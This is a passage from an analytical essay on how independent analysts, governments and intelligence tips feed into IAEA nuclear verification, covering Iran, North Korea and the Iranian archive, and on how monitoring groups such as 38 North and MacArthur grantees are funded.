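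An outside claim therefore can't serve as a finding of non-compliance, and it can't give the IAEA the protocol's wider access in a state that has not accepted the protocol. The agency also has weaker authority to act on claims about weapons work that involves no nuclear material. The Institute's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* describes a metal cylinder 36 metres long and at least 12 metres wide at an Iranian site. The Institute says its shape is consistent with earlier Iranian chambers for testing high explosives, but images alone can't fully identify it. In June 2026 the Institute complained that the IAEA's latest report did not address the weapons-related sites that the United States and Israel had bombed. The complaint is understandable, but the IAEA's job is to account for nuclear material, and a chamber for testing high explosives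 need not contain any.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* reports that interventions by outside analysts provoke "pushback" from both the IAEA and the test-ban organisation. It describes UN bodies as reacting to whatever is in the news, often on the basis of second-hand analysis by people whose interests may differ from those of member states.

### Russia's objection to third-party information

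Under the older safeguards rules, the IAEA inspected research reactors of the same type in the same way in every country. During the 2000s it began to look at each state as a whole and tailor inspections to it, an approach it called the state-level concept. By 2014 it had tailored plans for 53 states, for all of which it had already drawn the "broader conclusion" that their nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to the Vienna think tank VCDNP (2021), probably no other change to safeguards this century has drawn more criticism from member states.

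Russia had supported the reform until the June 2012 Board meeting, when it began to call the new approach discriminatory. Foreign Policy Blogs (2012), summarising the nuclear journalist Mark Hibbs, names Argentina and Brazil as other objectors and mentions the theory that Russia's shift was part of President Putin's tougher policy towards the West. Whatever Russia's motives, some of the questions had substance. States asked whether the agency could vet so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use on all states (Carnegie Endowment (2014)). Russia objected most strongly to third-party information, meaning anything that comes from neither the inspected state nor the IAEA's own inspections.

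In September 2012, the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked the agency to explain its state-level concept. The agency's first answer, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), left many states unsatisfied. After six technical meetings with them, the agency produced the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which runs to more than 60 pages. In it, the agency promised that the concept would create no new rights or duties, that staff would follow uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, and that accounting for nuclear material would remain the core of the work.

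Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative, welcomed these assurances but not the treatment of outside information. In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, Berdennikov (2014) pointed out that third parties include organisations and "even private individuals" as well as states. He accepted that the agency had the right to use such information, but complained that the 2014 document had no mechanism to guarantee the information's accuracy, so members had to trust the staff's judgment. He feared that intelligence services would turn the safeguards department into "their branch" by using it to check their own leads. He therefore wanted the agency to accept third-party information only if it was supplied officially and openly, and to disclose its origin and defend it before the Board.

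In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and the agency quickly established that they were forgeries. The case supports both sides of the argument over Berdennikov's rules, since a government did pass on false evidence, but the agency's staff caught it without those rules.

Under his remedy, a secret dossier from an intelligence agency would fail the test, but a think tank's report based on images that anyone can buy would come close to passing, because its evidence is already public. The rule would also have seriously undermined Rotblat's scheme, because an engineer who reported a secret plant could expect the accused government to learn where the report had come from.

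In September 2014 the General Conference adopted a safeguards resolution by consensus, but it did not impose Russia's rule on disclosure, so the IAEA kept its discretion. Russia continued to complain. Its UN mission later said that Moscow was still waiting for a comprehensive report on the concept. In another statement, reproduced by Iran Watch, Russia blamed the agency's difficulties with Iran on the lack of clear rules for information from third countries. That overstates the case, since Iran's own failure to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found caused much of the trouble. But the IAEA has never publicly explained how it decides that a claim is good enough to pursue, and it could probably do so without exposing any source.

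### The razed site at Lavizan-Shian

The best-known case in which an inspection followed a public image is that of Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran. An Iranian exile group had named the site in May 2003 and linked it to biological weapons. On 17 June 2004, the Institute published two commercial satellite images of it. The image from August 2003 showed a group of large buildings. By March 2004, the buildings were gone and much of the ground had been scraped away. The Institute asked whether Iran was hiding nuclear work.

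IAEA inspectors visited the site before the end of the month. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, which gave the agency a clear basis for its request to visit. Iran said the defence ministry had cleared the land to return it to the city after a dispute, and later supplied supporting documents. According to the agency's report of November 2004, a Physics Research Centre had worked there on defence against nuclear attack, among other things. Iran listed the centre's activities but declined to list its equipment.

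The inspectors found no sign of nuclear material in their soil and plant samples. The IAEA warned in the same report that this meant little, because the demolition would have made traces very hard to find. It could not verify what had happened in the buildings now that they were gone.

Inspectors visited Lavizan-Shian within a fortnight of the Institute's report, but the dates alone don't show that the report led to the visit. The Board was meeting in Vienna the week the report came out, and the American ambassador raised the site there. The agency could also buy images itself, had heard the exiles' allegations and was already asking about Iran's purchases of specialised equipment. Any of these could have led to the visit. Showing that the report caused it would require an internal agency record that gives the report as the reason, or evidence that the agency hadn't already known about the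 demolition.

The Institute's publication may have mattered more to Iran than to the IAEA. After newspapers around the world had printed the before-and-after images, refusing inspectors access would have looked like an admission. The images also showed what had stood at the site the previous summer, which an inspector arriving in June could not have seen. But they appeared too late to save any evidence.

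The IAEA took nearly 21 years to reach an answer. In its assessment of 31 May 2025, it concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian in 2003, in work relevant to setting off a nuclear weapon, confirming the Institute's suspicion. The agency probably based this conclusion mainly on documents that Israel had taken from Tehran in 2018, and no satellite image could have provided it.

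### Governments and the UN panel on North Korea

It is even harder to trace whether governments use outside findings. American law requires the State Department to report every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The public version gives the judgments, but much of the evidence is in classified annexes. The report often quotes the IAEA, so an outside finding could in principle reach it through the agency, but a reader would probably not recognize one. Sometimes the government publishes first. The 2020 report raised concerns about digging and year-round activity at Lop Nur, and the best-known private studies of the new construction there came out later.

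The United Nations' experts on North Korea were much more open about their sources. The Security Council created the panel in 2009 to monitor its sanctions, with up to seven experts at first and eight from 2013, including one from each of the five permanent members. The panel printed commercial satellite images of nuclear sites such as Yongbyon in its reports and cited outside groups, including 38 North, in the footnotes, so analysts could see outside findings enter an official record. Those findings carried some weight because a Russian and a Chinese expert had worked on the reports. These experts could also weaken a report, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel to rewrite one.

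On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ran out a month later. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep it, and China abstained. That October, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. Because the team has no UN mandate and no Russian or Chinese members, it can publish without negotiating every sentence with Moscow and Beijing, but they can also dismiss whatever it publishes. Its first two reports, both in 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and North Korean hackers and IT workers abroad, so they didn't replace the panel's regular coverage of nuclear sites.

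The IAEA still reports on North Korea, although its inspectors have been out of the country since 2009. Its reports came to include the suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, which CNS researchers had publicly located in 2018. For years the IAEA could say only that the building, seen in satellite images, had some features of an enrichment plant. Stronger evidence came in September 2024, when North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the hall in the photographs was consistent with the main building at Kangson.

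### Iran without inspectors

Iran now presents a similar problem on a larger scale, since it had far more declared material for inspectors to lose track of. Inspectors lost access in stages. According to the IAEA's February 2026 report, they had since visited 12 of the 13 facilities that the June 2025 bombing missed, but none of the bombed ones. The remaining facility was a reactor in the early stages of construction. After new attacks began on 28 February 2026, Bushehr was the only facility they could visit. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) is wrong to say that Bushehr is the only facility inspected since June 2025.

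The IAEA has relied on commercial images and open sources for the rest. Its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), shows what they can reveal. On 3 March staff saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. On 27 March Iran reported an attack on its heavy-water plant at Khondab, and two days later the agency confirmed severe damage from an image. At Bushehr it saw a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The Annapurna Express' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* notes that Planet was delaying its pictures of the region by 14 days that month, so the agency must have had a faster supplier or special terms.

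The agency also saw activity at Natanz and at the underground plant at Fordow but could not establish its purpose, a problem that affects most of the important questions.

| Question | What images have shown | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the 60 per cent enriched uranium? | A truck with 18 containers, and later traffic, at the Isfahan tunnels | Entering the tunnels, checking seals and measuring the contents |
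| Where is the enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025, and does it hold uranium? | Damage around the tunnels where it may be | A visit, with the building's design in hand |
| How many centrifuges does Iran have? | Damage to known plants | Counting machines and parts, which inspectors have not been able to do since 2021 |
| Is Iran enriching uranium now? | Vehicles and building work | Inspection and sampling inside |

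Even basic facts about the declared plant are in dispute. The Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the Isfahan tunnels, which it describes as heavily damaged. Diplomats who spoke to Reuters also believe the plant is there. Iran told the IAEA that the plant had been "subjected to" attack, but in April 2026 Grossi said it had apparently not been hit. These statements could all be true if bombs closed the tunnel entrances and left the halls behind them intact, but nobody outside Iran can check whether that happened.

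The enriched uranium is the most serious uncertainty. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly what a country needs for one bomb. Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms was about 60 per cent uranium-235, so

$$\frac{440.9 \times 0.6}{25} \approx 10.6$$

This is consistent with Grossi's warning that the stock could yield up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the whole stock would take up only about 130 litres, less than a full bathtub. The containers are much bigger and have to be kept apart to prevent a chain reaction, but a few ordinary lorries could carry them.

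Analysts have drawn different conclusions from the trucks they can see. On 22 June 2025, the day of the American strikes, Michigan Public reported that Albright and Lewis both took trucks at Isfahan and Fordow as evidence that the attack might have missed the uranium. The trucks seemed to be sealing tunnel entrances. Diaz-Maurin's *Iran likely transferred highly enriched uranium to Isfahan before the June strikes* put more weight on the truck with 18 containers, though some analysts suspect it was a decoy. Grossi told the Associated Press (*UN nuclear chief*, 2026) that much of the stock was probably still at Isfahan, with roughly 200 kilograms in the tunnels, but he called this a "best estimate". The Institute lists Fordow, an older tunnel site at Natanz and nearby Pickaxe Mountain as other possible hiding places, and it criticised the IAEA for putting less detail in its report than Grossi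 gave to journalists. This outside criticism was useful because member states vote on the reports.

More frequent images would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because one missed lorry is enough to make the estimate wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 3 per cent chance each month that Iran moves the uranium without anyone noticing. After 17 months, the chance that it is still in place is $0.97^{17}$, or about 60 per cent. Inspectors, by contrast, could account for all 17 months in one visit if they found the IAEA's seals intact and the containers still behind them. The agency's standard is to verify such material every month.

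There is little sign of that visit. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at that month's Board meeting. Iran has a point about the threats, but the agency holds that no threat suspends the agreement.

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Szilard also wanted large rewards for informants, but he wanted an international commission to receive their reports and check that they stayed alive. The United States has bombed Iran twice in two years, and Iranians who respond to its offer have no such protection. Iran raised the reward in a letter to the IAEA, alongside the need to keep the agency's work confidential, so the offer may also have given Iran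 another excuse to keep inspectors out.

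## Are the findings independent of intelligence agencies?

Defense One reports that some outside analysts are former senior officials who keep informal links with weapons inspectors and intelligence leaders. Several well-known findings also began with information from a government. If a government calls a building an enrichment plant and a think tank agrees, the agreement adds little evidence when the think tank got the claim from the same government.

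### Why a government would share what it knows

A government that has found another country's secret nuclear site often has a good reason to keep quiet. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson) calls this the disclosure dilemma. Going public puts pressure on a rival (the "incrimination benefit"), but the rival may work out how the government knew and hide things better (the "adaptation cost"). After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian forces went back and scattered the evidence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had lied about its weapons programme, but kept them to itself.

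If a government publishes only its conclusion, other states can't test the claim, and they know that the government has a stake in the outcome. Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that takes in the raw intelligence, keeps it secret, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, agrees that such sharing is critical to verification, though risky for both sides. The IAEA did something similar in 2011, when it published evidence of Iranian weapons research. Much of the evidence was intelligence from member states, and the agency tried to head off criticism by pointing out that ten states had supplied broadly consistent information (Carnegie Endowment).

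Carnegie and Carson write about international bodies and mention non-governmental groups only in passing, but their theory helps explain why an official might go to a think tank instead. A think tank is poorly suited to keeping secrets because its business is publishing, but it can replace secret evidence with public evidence. If an official passes on a set of coordinates, the think tank can buy a commercial image of the site, and the debate is then about the image. The accused state learns that someone found the site but not how. The claim looks neutral, and inspectors or allies can cite it without relying on a secret dossier, which is the kind of source Russia objects to.

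The official tells the think tank where to point the camera, which saves it a great deal of money and searching. The think tank also gets press coverage and some influence over policy, but the official chooses the subject.

### Degrees of dependence

| What the analyst received | Example | What a reader can repeat | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond public data | The Chinese missile silos of 2021, very nearly | The whole search | Very little |
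| A tip about where to look | Natanz, 2002; Kangson, 2018 | The study of the site | Who gave the tip, and why |
| A leaked inspection report | The Institute's 2025 analysis of Iranian explosive tests | The reasoning, if the report is online | The leaker, and the evidence behind the report |
| Files that a government hands over | The Iranian archive | Comparison with outside evidence | Whatever the supplier held back |

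Few findings belong entirely in the top row. Even the silo search followed a rumour in Washington. Publishing before the inspectors do is also weak evidence of independence. *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) says that the specialist news service NK Pro reported the expansion of an older North Korean enrichment plant at Yongbyon in September 2026, and that the IAEA confirmed it in November. Those dates can't show what led NK Pro to the building.

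Leaked inspection reports may also rest on material from intelligence agencies, though they look safer than tips because an international agency has already checked the contents. The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to member states in confidence, and they usually leak quickly. In 2025 the Institute used a confidential report of 31 May to argue that Iran had carried out implosion tests in 2003 and concealed them (Barry, in *Think Tank*). The tests would have prepared for a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete device with natural or depleted uranium instead of the bomb material. The IAEA's report probably drew heavily on the files Israel took from Tehran, so a reader who treats the Institute and the IAEA as separate sources may be counting one Israeli source twice.

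### Natanz, 2002

Many people credit an Iranian exile group with discovering the enrichment plant at Natanz. On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, a spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak (NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012)). The group named the right sites but thought Natanz would make reactor fuel.

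American intelligence already knew about the site. Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) quotes an article by the journalist Mark Hibbs from 23 December 2002. Hibbs's sources told him that American analysts had spent about a year using spy-satellite pictures and records of Iranian purchases to firm up their suspicion that Natanz was an enrichment plant. Washington had given the IAEA the exact coordinates about six months before the article, so probably some weeks before the press conference. A handful of staff in Vienna then studied commercial pictures of the two sites.

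The Institute bought its own pictures that autumn, using the exiles' information to find the sites, and CNN broadcast them on 12 December. The exiles had described Natanz as a fuel factory, but the Institute judged from the buildings that this was unlikely and that the site was possibly an enrichment plant, most likely with gas centrifuges. It also cited "confidential sources" without describing them (Institute for Science and International Security).

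The State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, then told reporters that the images reinforced America's "already grave concern" and that Iran had been caught building a secret underground site (Acronym Institute). The United States could therefore accuse Iran publicly without releasing its own images. Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts this, but that doesn't show that American officials arranged the publication.

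Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and found centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, reported that the IAEA considered the machines sophisticated and the result of a large, expensive effort. A State Department official said the inspectors were "taken aback" by how far Iran had got, according to Arms Control Wonk's *More on NCRI and Iran* (2006). Two months earlier, an official in Vienna had worried that the halls might be empty. Either the US government didn't know how advanced the plant was, or it hadn't told the IAEA.

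Nobody has settled where the exiles got their information. Lewis thinks someone leaked the American findings to them and they garbled the details. Militarist Monitor's *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop* cites Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, who told *The New Yorker* that "a friendly government" had given the information to more than one opposition group. He smiled when the interviewer asked whether he meant Israel. Hassan Rowhani, who led Iran's nuclear negotiations, gave the exiles more credit, saying in a 2004 speech that they had visited the area, taken pictures and gathered information by telephone. He also blamed satellites and one or two spies inside Iran's atomic energy organisation.

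The exiles' mistake about fuel doesn't show where they got their information, since they could have made it after seeing only a building site or by repeating a leak they half understood. Their later record is slightly more informative. An IAEA official told Kerr, in *Exiles and Iran Intel*, that none of the group's later reports had led the agency to a smoking gun. That is easier to explain if someone gave the group the information about Natanz than if it had a good network of its own. Still, the group had also named Lavizan-Shian, where suspicions of nuclear work proved correct. Rowhani may also be right that information about Natanz came from several sources at once.

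The tip was good, whoever supplied it, and anyone with the money could buy the same pictures. The Institute added a better reading of the site and a great deal of publicity. But a reader in December 2002 could not tell how much of the judgment about centrifuges came from the shape of the buildings and how much from the confidential sources.

### Kangson, 2018

The Kangson case began with a North Korean defector, who told South Korea about an enrichment plant near his workplace. He did not claim to have worked inside it. By about 2016 South Korea had passed his story to its allies without saying whether it believed him, and several began their own investigations.

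In *Revisiting Kangsong*, Albright (2018) describes how the Kangsong site became public. He had been discussing it with officials for months when he released slides about it on 25 May 2018, against the wishes of governments and without knowing its exact location. He hoped to get the uncertainties on record before someone leaked the story without them. The United States and North Korea were also preparing for a summit, and he wanted to argue that a deal closing only the Yongbyon complex would be worth little if North Korea could enrich uranium elsewhere.

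*On the Question of Another North Korean Centrifuge Plant* (Albright, 2018), a set of slides, acknowledges in its summary that senior officials in at least one government did not believe the site was a centrifuge plant. It also cites "more than two independent governmental sources" for a description of the building, but these sources may not have been independent if their governments had all started with information from the same defector.

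Suppose a reader gives a suspect building a one in ten chance of holding centrifuges, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each source's report is three times as likely if the centrifuges are there as if they aren't (the numbers are invented). With $n$ independent sources, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^{n}$$

Three independent sources raise the chance to 75 per cent. If all three are repeating the defector, they count as one source, and the chance is only 25 per cent. The governments did some analysis of their own, so the right figure for Kangson was probably between the two.

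The CNS team needed a second leak to find the building. On 30 June *The Washington Post* and NK Pro reported that American intelligence called the site Kangson, which Lewis's team recognised as the colonial-era name for the town of Chollima. According to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018), the team then examined the large facilities in the area. North Korean propaganda showed the country's leaders visiting all but one. That building stood inside a walled compound, and in eight winter images its roof was free of snow while snow covered the roofs around it.

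The American official who confirmed the find established which building the intelligence agencies meant, but not what was inside it. *The Diplomat* nevertheless stated as fact that it was an enrichment plant, although Lewis said in the same article that his team could not tell. In December 2020 a source familiar with American intelligence reporting also told Reuters that the evidence was not conclusive (Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*).

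Once the location was public, other people could test the claim. Governments had estimated that the plant held 6,000 to 12,000 centrifuges. Albright measured the main hall at 110 metres by 50 and calculated from Pakistani plants of the same design that one floor would hold at most about 6,300. Fitting more would have required a second floor, an odd choice for a country's first plant. He could not find the cooling units such a plant should have, and he saw far more lorries than at Yongbyon. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) went further and rejected the identification.

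The American assessment now looks right. CNS and NK Pro judged that the centrifuge hall in the 2024 photographs of Kim Jong Un was probably at Kangson (NK News' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant*). In September 2026 the IAEA reported that North Korea had begun operating an expanded annex there (The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). The sceptics still had good reason to ask questions in 2018, because the public evidence then fitted several kinds of factory.

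### The Iranian archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of Iran's records of its past weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu unveiled them on 30 April and said they included about 55,000 pages and 183 discs. Eight days later President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, which Netanyahu had long opposed.

Israel shared the material with allied governments and the IAEA, and chose what everyone else could see. That July it showed reporters from three American newspapers selected documents, and in January 2019 it gave a group of Harvard scholars samples and briefings. The Institute received enough to write a long series of reports and a book. One early report used the files to argue that Iran had done high-explosive weapons research at the Parchin military complex (The Algemeiner's *Israeli Intelligence Trove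 Reveals Shortcomings of Iran Nuclear Inspections by IAEA* (2018)).

FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argued from the archive that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to build five warheads. This went further than the IAEA, which had judged in 2015 that Iran's weapons work never got beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. FDD also described "deception folders" in which Iranian officials recorded what they had falsely told inspectors. The Institute and FDD are not fully independent readers of these files, since FDD's *David Albright* lists several pieces that Albright wrote with one of FDD's analysts.

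The researchers could compare the documents with satellite pictures and with what inspectors already knew. At Parchin, for example, the IAEA had found two particles of man-made uranium in 2015, too few to prove anything by themselves. The best test came in 2020, when the archive reportedly led inspectors to two of the undeclared sites where their samples contained uranium. This would be very hard to explain if the relevant files were forgeries.

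Analysts can sometimes find faults in a document without knowing where it came from. In 2012 the Associated Press published a graph from an unnamed country as a sign that Iran was working on a bomb. The story prompted Hibbs to write about the risks of third-party data (LobeLog's *IAEA Reliance on Third-Party Data Could Compromise Political Credibility*). Physicists soon noticed that the graph's figures for energy and power did not agree. The error could have come from a forger or a careless Iranian scientist, but it was a good reason not to rely on the graph.

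Selective disclosure is harder to detect than forgery. *The New York Times*, whose reporter was among the three, pointed out that the Israelis had picked the documents and could have left out anything that helped Iran's case. Israel also withheld some technical material to avoid helping others build nuclear weapons, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot judge what is missing.

Israel's selective release of the pages weakens some claims more than others. If the minutes of a meeting about explosives are genuine, they show that the meeting took place, regardless of how many other pages Israel withheld. A claim that Iran was close to a bomb is less secure, because a missing file might record a failed test or a cancelled order. A claim that Iran never really stopped is less secure still, because it depends on there being no order to stop in the pages outsiders haven't seen.

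### What a reader would need to know

Government involvement is not a reason to reject these findings. Natanz was a centrifuge plant and Kangson very probably is one, and in both cases a tip let the public examine a site that officials knew about but had not disclosed. The United States had watched Kangson for more than a decade without saying so. But Carnegie and Carson point out that states can release or withhold secrets to decide who gets scrutinised, and they assume that states protect their friends. No government is known to have given a think tank a comparable archive about an ally.

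Analysts could disclose much about their sources without exposing anyone. Saying that a tip came from a government, and whether that government had it first-hand, would let readers avoid counting one defector three times. The date of the tip would show whether it arrived just before a summit or a vote. For a set of documents, readers need to know who chose them, roughly how many there were, and whether the supplier could ask for changes before publication. Analysts could also disclose failed tips. Albright says one government gave him the names of four other supposed North Korean centrifuge plants, all from defectors, and none of them was Kangson. Readers can better judge how far to trust such tips from that record than from another anonymous confirmation.

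His October 2018 paper is a fairly good model because it traces the story back to the defector and describes the disagreements among governments. Ashdown recommends going further with "research warrants", an idea from cybersecurity researchers, who publish their reasons for starting an investigation along with the results. He also cites the investigative group Bellingcat's rule of treating anonymous information only as a lead. Lewis's cautious statement about Kangson met that standard, but *The Diplomat*'s unqualified one did not.

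Analysts can't disclose what a supplier withheld, because they usually don't know. Finding out requires access that the supplier doesn't control, such as inspectors had when they took samples in Iran in 2020.

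## Who pays for independent monitoring?

Whoever pays a monitoring centre's analysts can influence which investigations happen and whether the centre survives, whereas a government that supplies a tip can influence only one investigation. There is little public evidence of donors changing a finding, but losing a large donor closed 38 North's first host in 2018 and left much of the field short of money after 2021.

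### What the work costs

Most of the money for independent monitoring goes to staff. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes research and argues for treaties, had a budget of $1.6 million and 11.5 full-time staff in 2021, according to its *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. That is about $139,000 per job, including rent and other overheads. If a satellite image costs $300, one job costs as much as about 460 images. Some software, such as Google Earth and the mapping program QGIS, is free.

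Images become expensive when an analyst needs them regularly. At $300 an image, weekly images of each of ten sites would cost $156,000 a year, more than another member of staff. Free images from suppliers are therefore a substantial form of funding. Planet gives university researchers limited free access, and Vantor supplies pictures to news organisations. Readers may learn of such a gift only from the credit under the picture.

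The price of a whole project is occasionally public. In January 2026 a group of donors awarded $473,500 to the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London for an open-source estimate of China's nuclear programme (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026)). At the Arms Control Association's cost per job, the grant would pay one person for about three and a half years if none of it were spent on images.

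It is harder to find out what the best-known monitors spend. CNS belongs to Middlebury College and 38 North to the Stimson Center, and each parent files one tax return for everything it does. FAS and the Institute file their own, but the public version of an American charity's return need not name its donors. Outsiders can trace money from private foundations, which must list their grants, but have no similar way to trace gifts from companies or foreign governments.

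Most centres have several sources of funding. NTI has long commissioned country profiles from CNS, which has also done contract research for US government agencies. Universities provide offices and some salaries. Foundations have been especially important for work that no government would commission, such as the first volume of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, which the Ford Foundation funded.

### How 38 North lost its host

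The South Korean government gave 2.1 billion won ($1.87 million) a year to the US-Korea Institute at Johns Hopkins University, which ran 38 North. An official at the state-run institute that handled the money told Kim Bo-eun that this was about 60 per cent of the think tank's budget (*Disputed US think tank to close in May*, 2018). On 6 April 2018, three weeks before the leaders of the two Koreas met, Seoul formally announced that it would stop paying, according to The SAIS Observer's *SAIS Think Tank to Close Doors after 12 Years* (2018).

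The two sides gave different reasons. South Korean legislators had asked for records of how the institute spent the money. Sources in the National Assembly told Choi (2018) that the institute had neglected the request, while another Washington institute with the same funder supplied its records and had no trouble. Jae Ku, the director of the institute that was closing, told Kim Jae-kyoung (2018) that Seoul had kept making "unacceptable" demands about staff and operating rules. The institute's chairman, the former diplomat Robert Gallucci, said it was closing because it had refused to change its leadership, and called the pressure "utterly inappropriate meddling" (AP's *US think tank on Korea to close as SKorea cuts funds* (2018)). Both accounts could be true, since legislators may have wanted the spending records while officials wanted a new director.

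Neither account involves a demand to change an article. 38 North (2018) promised readers that the website would continue after its parent institution closed, and in May it announced its move to the Stimson Center. Its editors still had to find a new home during the busiest weeks of Korean diplomacy in years. A government that disliked a website's analysis could cause the same disruption without mentioning the analysis. Other institutes that take Korean money also saw the damage a dispute could do, and nobody can measure whether they became more cautious.

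### MacArthur's big bet

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest American foundations, set up a formal programme on peace and security in 1984. By its own count, it provided $460 million over three decades to strengthen nuclear security (MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*). That money supported scientists' meetings, university programmes and research centres.

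Julia Stasch, the foundation's new president, inherited 18 programmes in 2014 and replaced many of them with a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a measurable goal. The nuclear bet was that the world could stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium usable in weapons and eliminate the existing stocks. The plan was for grants to help strengthen treaties and institutions by 2025, and for governments to agree by 2030 to end production and remove the stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

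It hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the strategy. The *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) credits the grantees with credible policy proposals and with keeping diplomatic channels open. It also links their work to a few national decisions, such as American funding for research into submarine reactors that don't need highly enriched uranium. But it found no "clear line of sight" to the goals for 2025 or 2030. Talks on a treaty to stop producing bomb material had stalled, and the United States had left several agreements. Most of the progress on treaties and diplomacy was "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline.

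In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation told grantees that it would leave the field. It committed a final $30 million, which it called a capstone, for 2021 to 2023. The money was meant to bring in new people, challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence, study the risks of expanding nuclear power, and support a few core organisations. The first 28 recipients included the Stimson Center and CNS's parent institute in Monterey (MacArthur Foundation). The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* lists 14 more in the last round, including FAS and Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

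### How much of the field's money was it?

The MacArthur Foundation reportedly estimated that it provided around 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. The estimate includes funding for advocacy, education and unofficial diplomacy, but leaves out government contracts, universities' own money and free images. It therefore isn't MacArthur's share of funding for independent monitoring, which nobody seems to have calculated.

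Other estimates of MacArthur's share range from about a third to just over half. In Politico's *'A big blow'* (Bender, 2021), Matthew Bunn, who runs a Harvard programme on nuclear policy, put it at "something like 40 to 55 percent" of non-government funding worldwide. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) put MacArthur's grants at about $15 million a year out of $47 million, or 32 per cent. Toma had run an association of peace and security funders and used its database.

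The choice of years may explain much of the difference. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives the database's total as $83.7 million for 2018 and $33.5 million for 2020. A foundation giving $15 million would have supplied 18 per cent of the first total and 45 per cent of the second, so a single percentage can mislead. This is only a rough reconciliation, because MacArthur's grants also varied from year to year and the later totals may have been incomplete.

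### Too little impact, or new priorities?

The foundation said it ended its nuclear programme because of a lack of progress. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to the strategy's goals within its timeframe. Big bets were also meant to be temporary, although the nuclear programme ended earlier than planned.

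Many grantees thought the evaluation was a poor reason to leave the field altogether. The Arms Control Association asked why the board had not changed its goal and moved the money to work that was succeeding. The evaluators had themselves said that a different strategy or better political conditions might improve the prospects. They collected their evidence between May 2019 and June 2020, when the Trump administration was leaving arms control agreements. By February 2021, President Biden was in office and had just agreed with Russia to extend New START for five years.

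Changes inside the foundation support the view that its priorities had shifted. John Palfrey became president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left for another funder, the Ploughshares Fund, in 2020. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Krepon complained that the new leadership was abandoning one problem it couldn't eradicate to bet on another, homelessness. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy, in *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that a foundation has to end programmes to "change with the times" and support a more diverse set of grantees.

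The explanations are compatible. The evaluation gave the board a good reason to end the bet on weapons-usable material, which was probably unrealistic from the start. The change of leadership better explains why the board stopped all nuclear grants, a step the evaluation gave it no reason to take. Outsiders can't say how much each reason mattered without access to the board's discussions.

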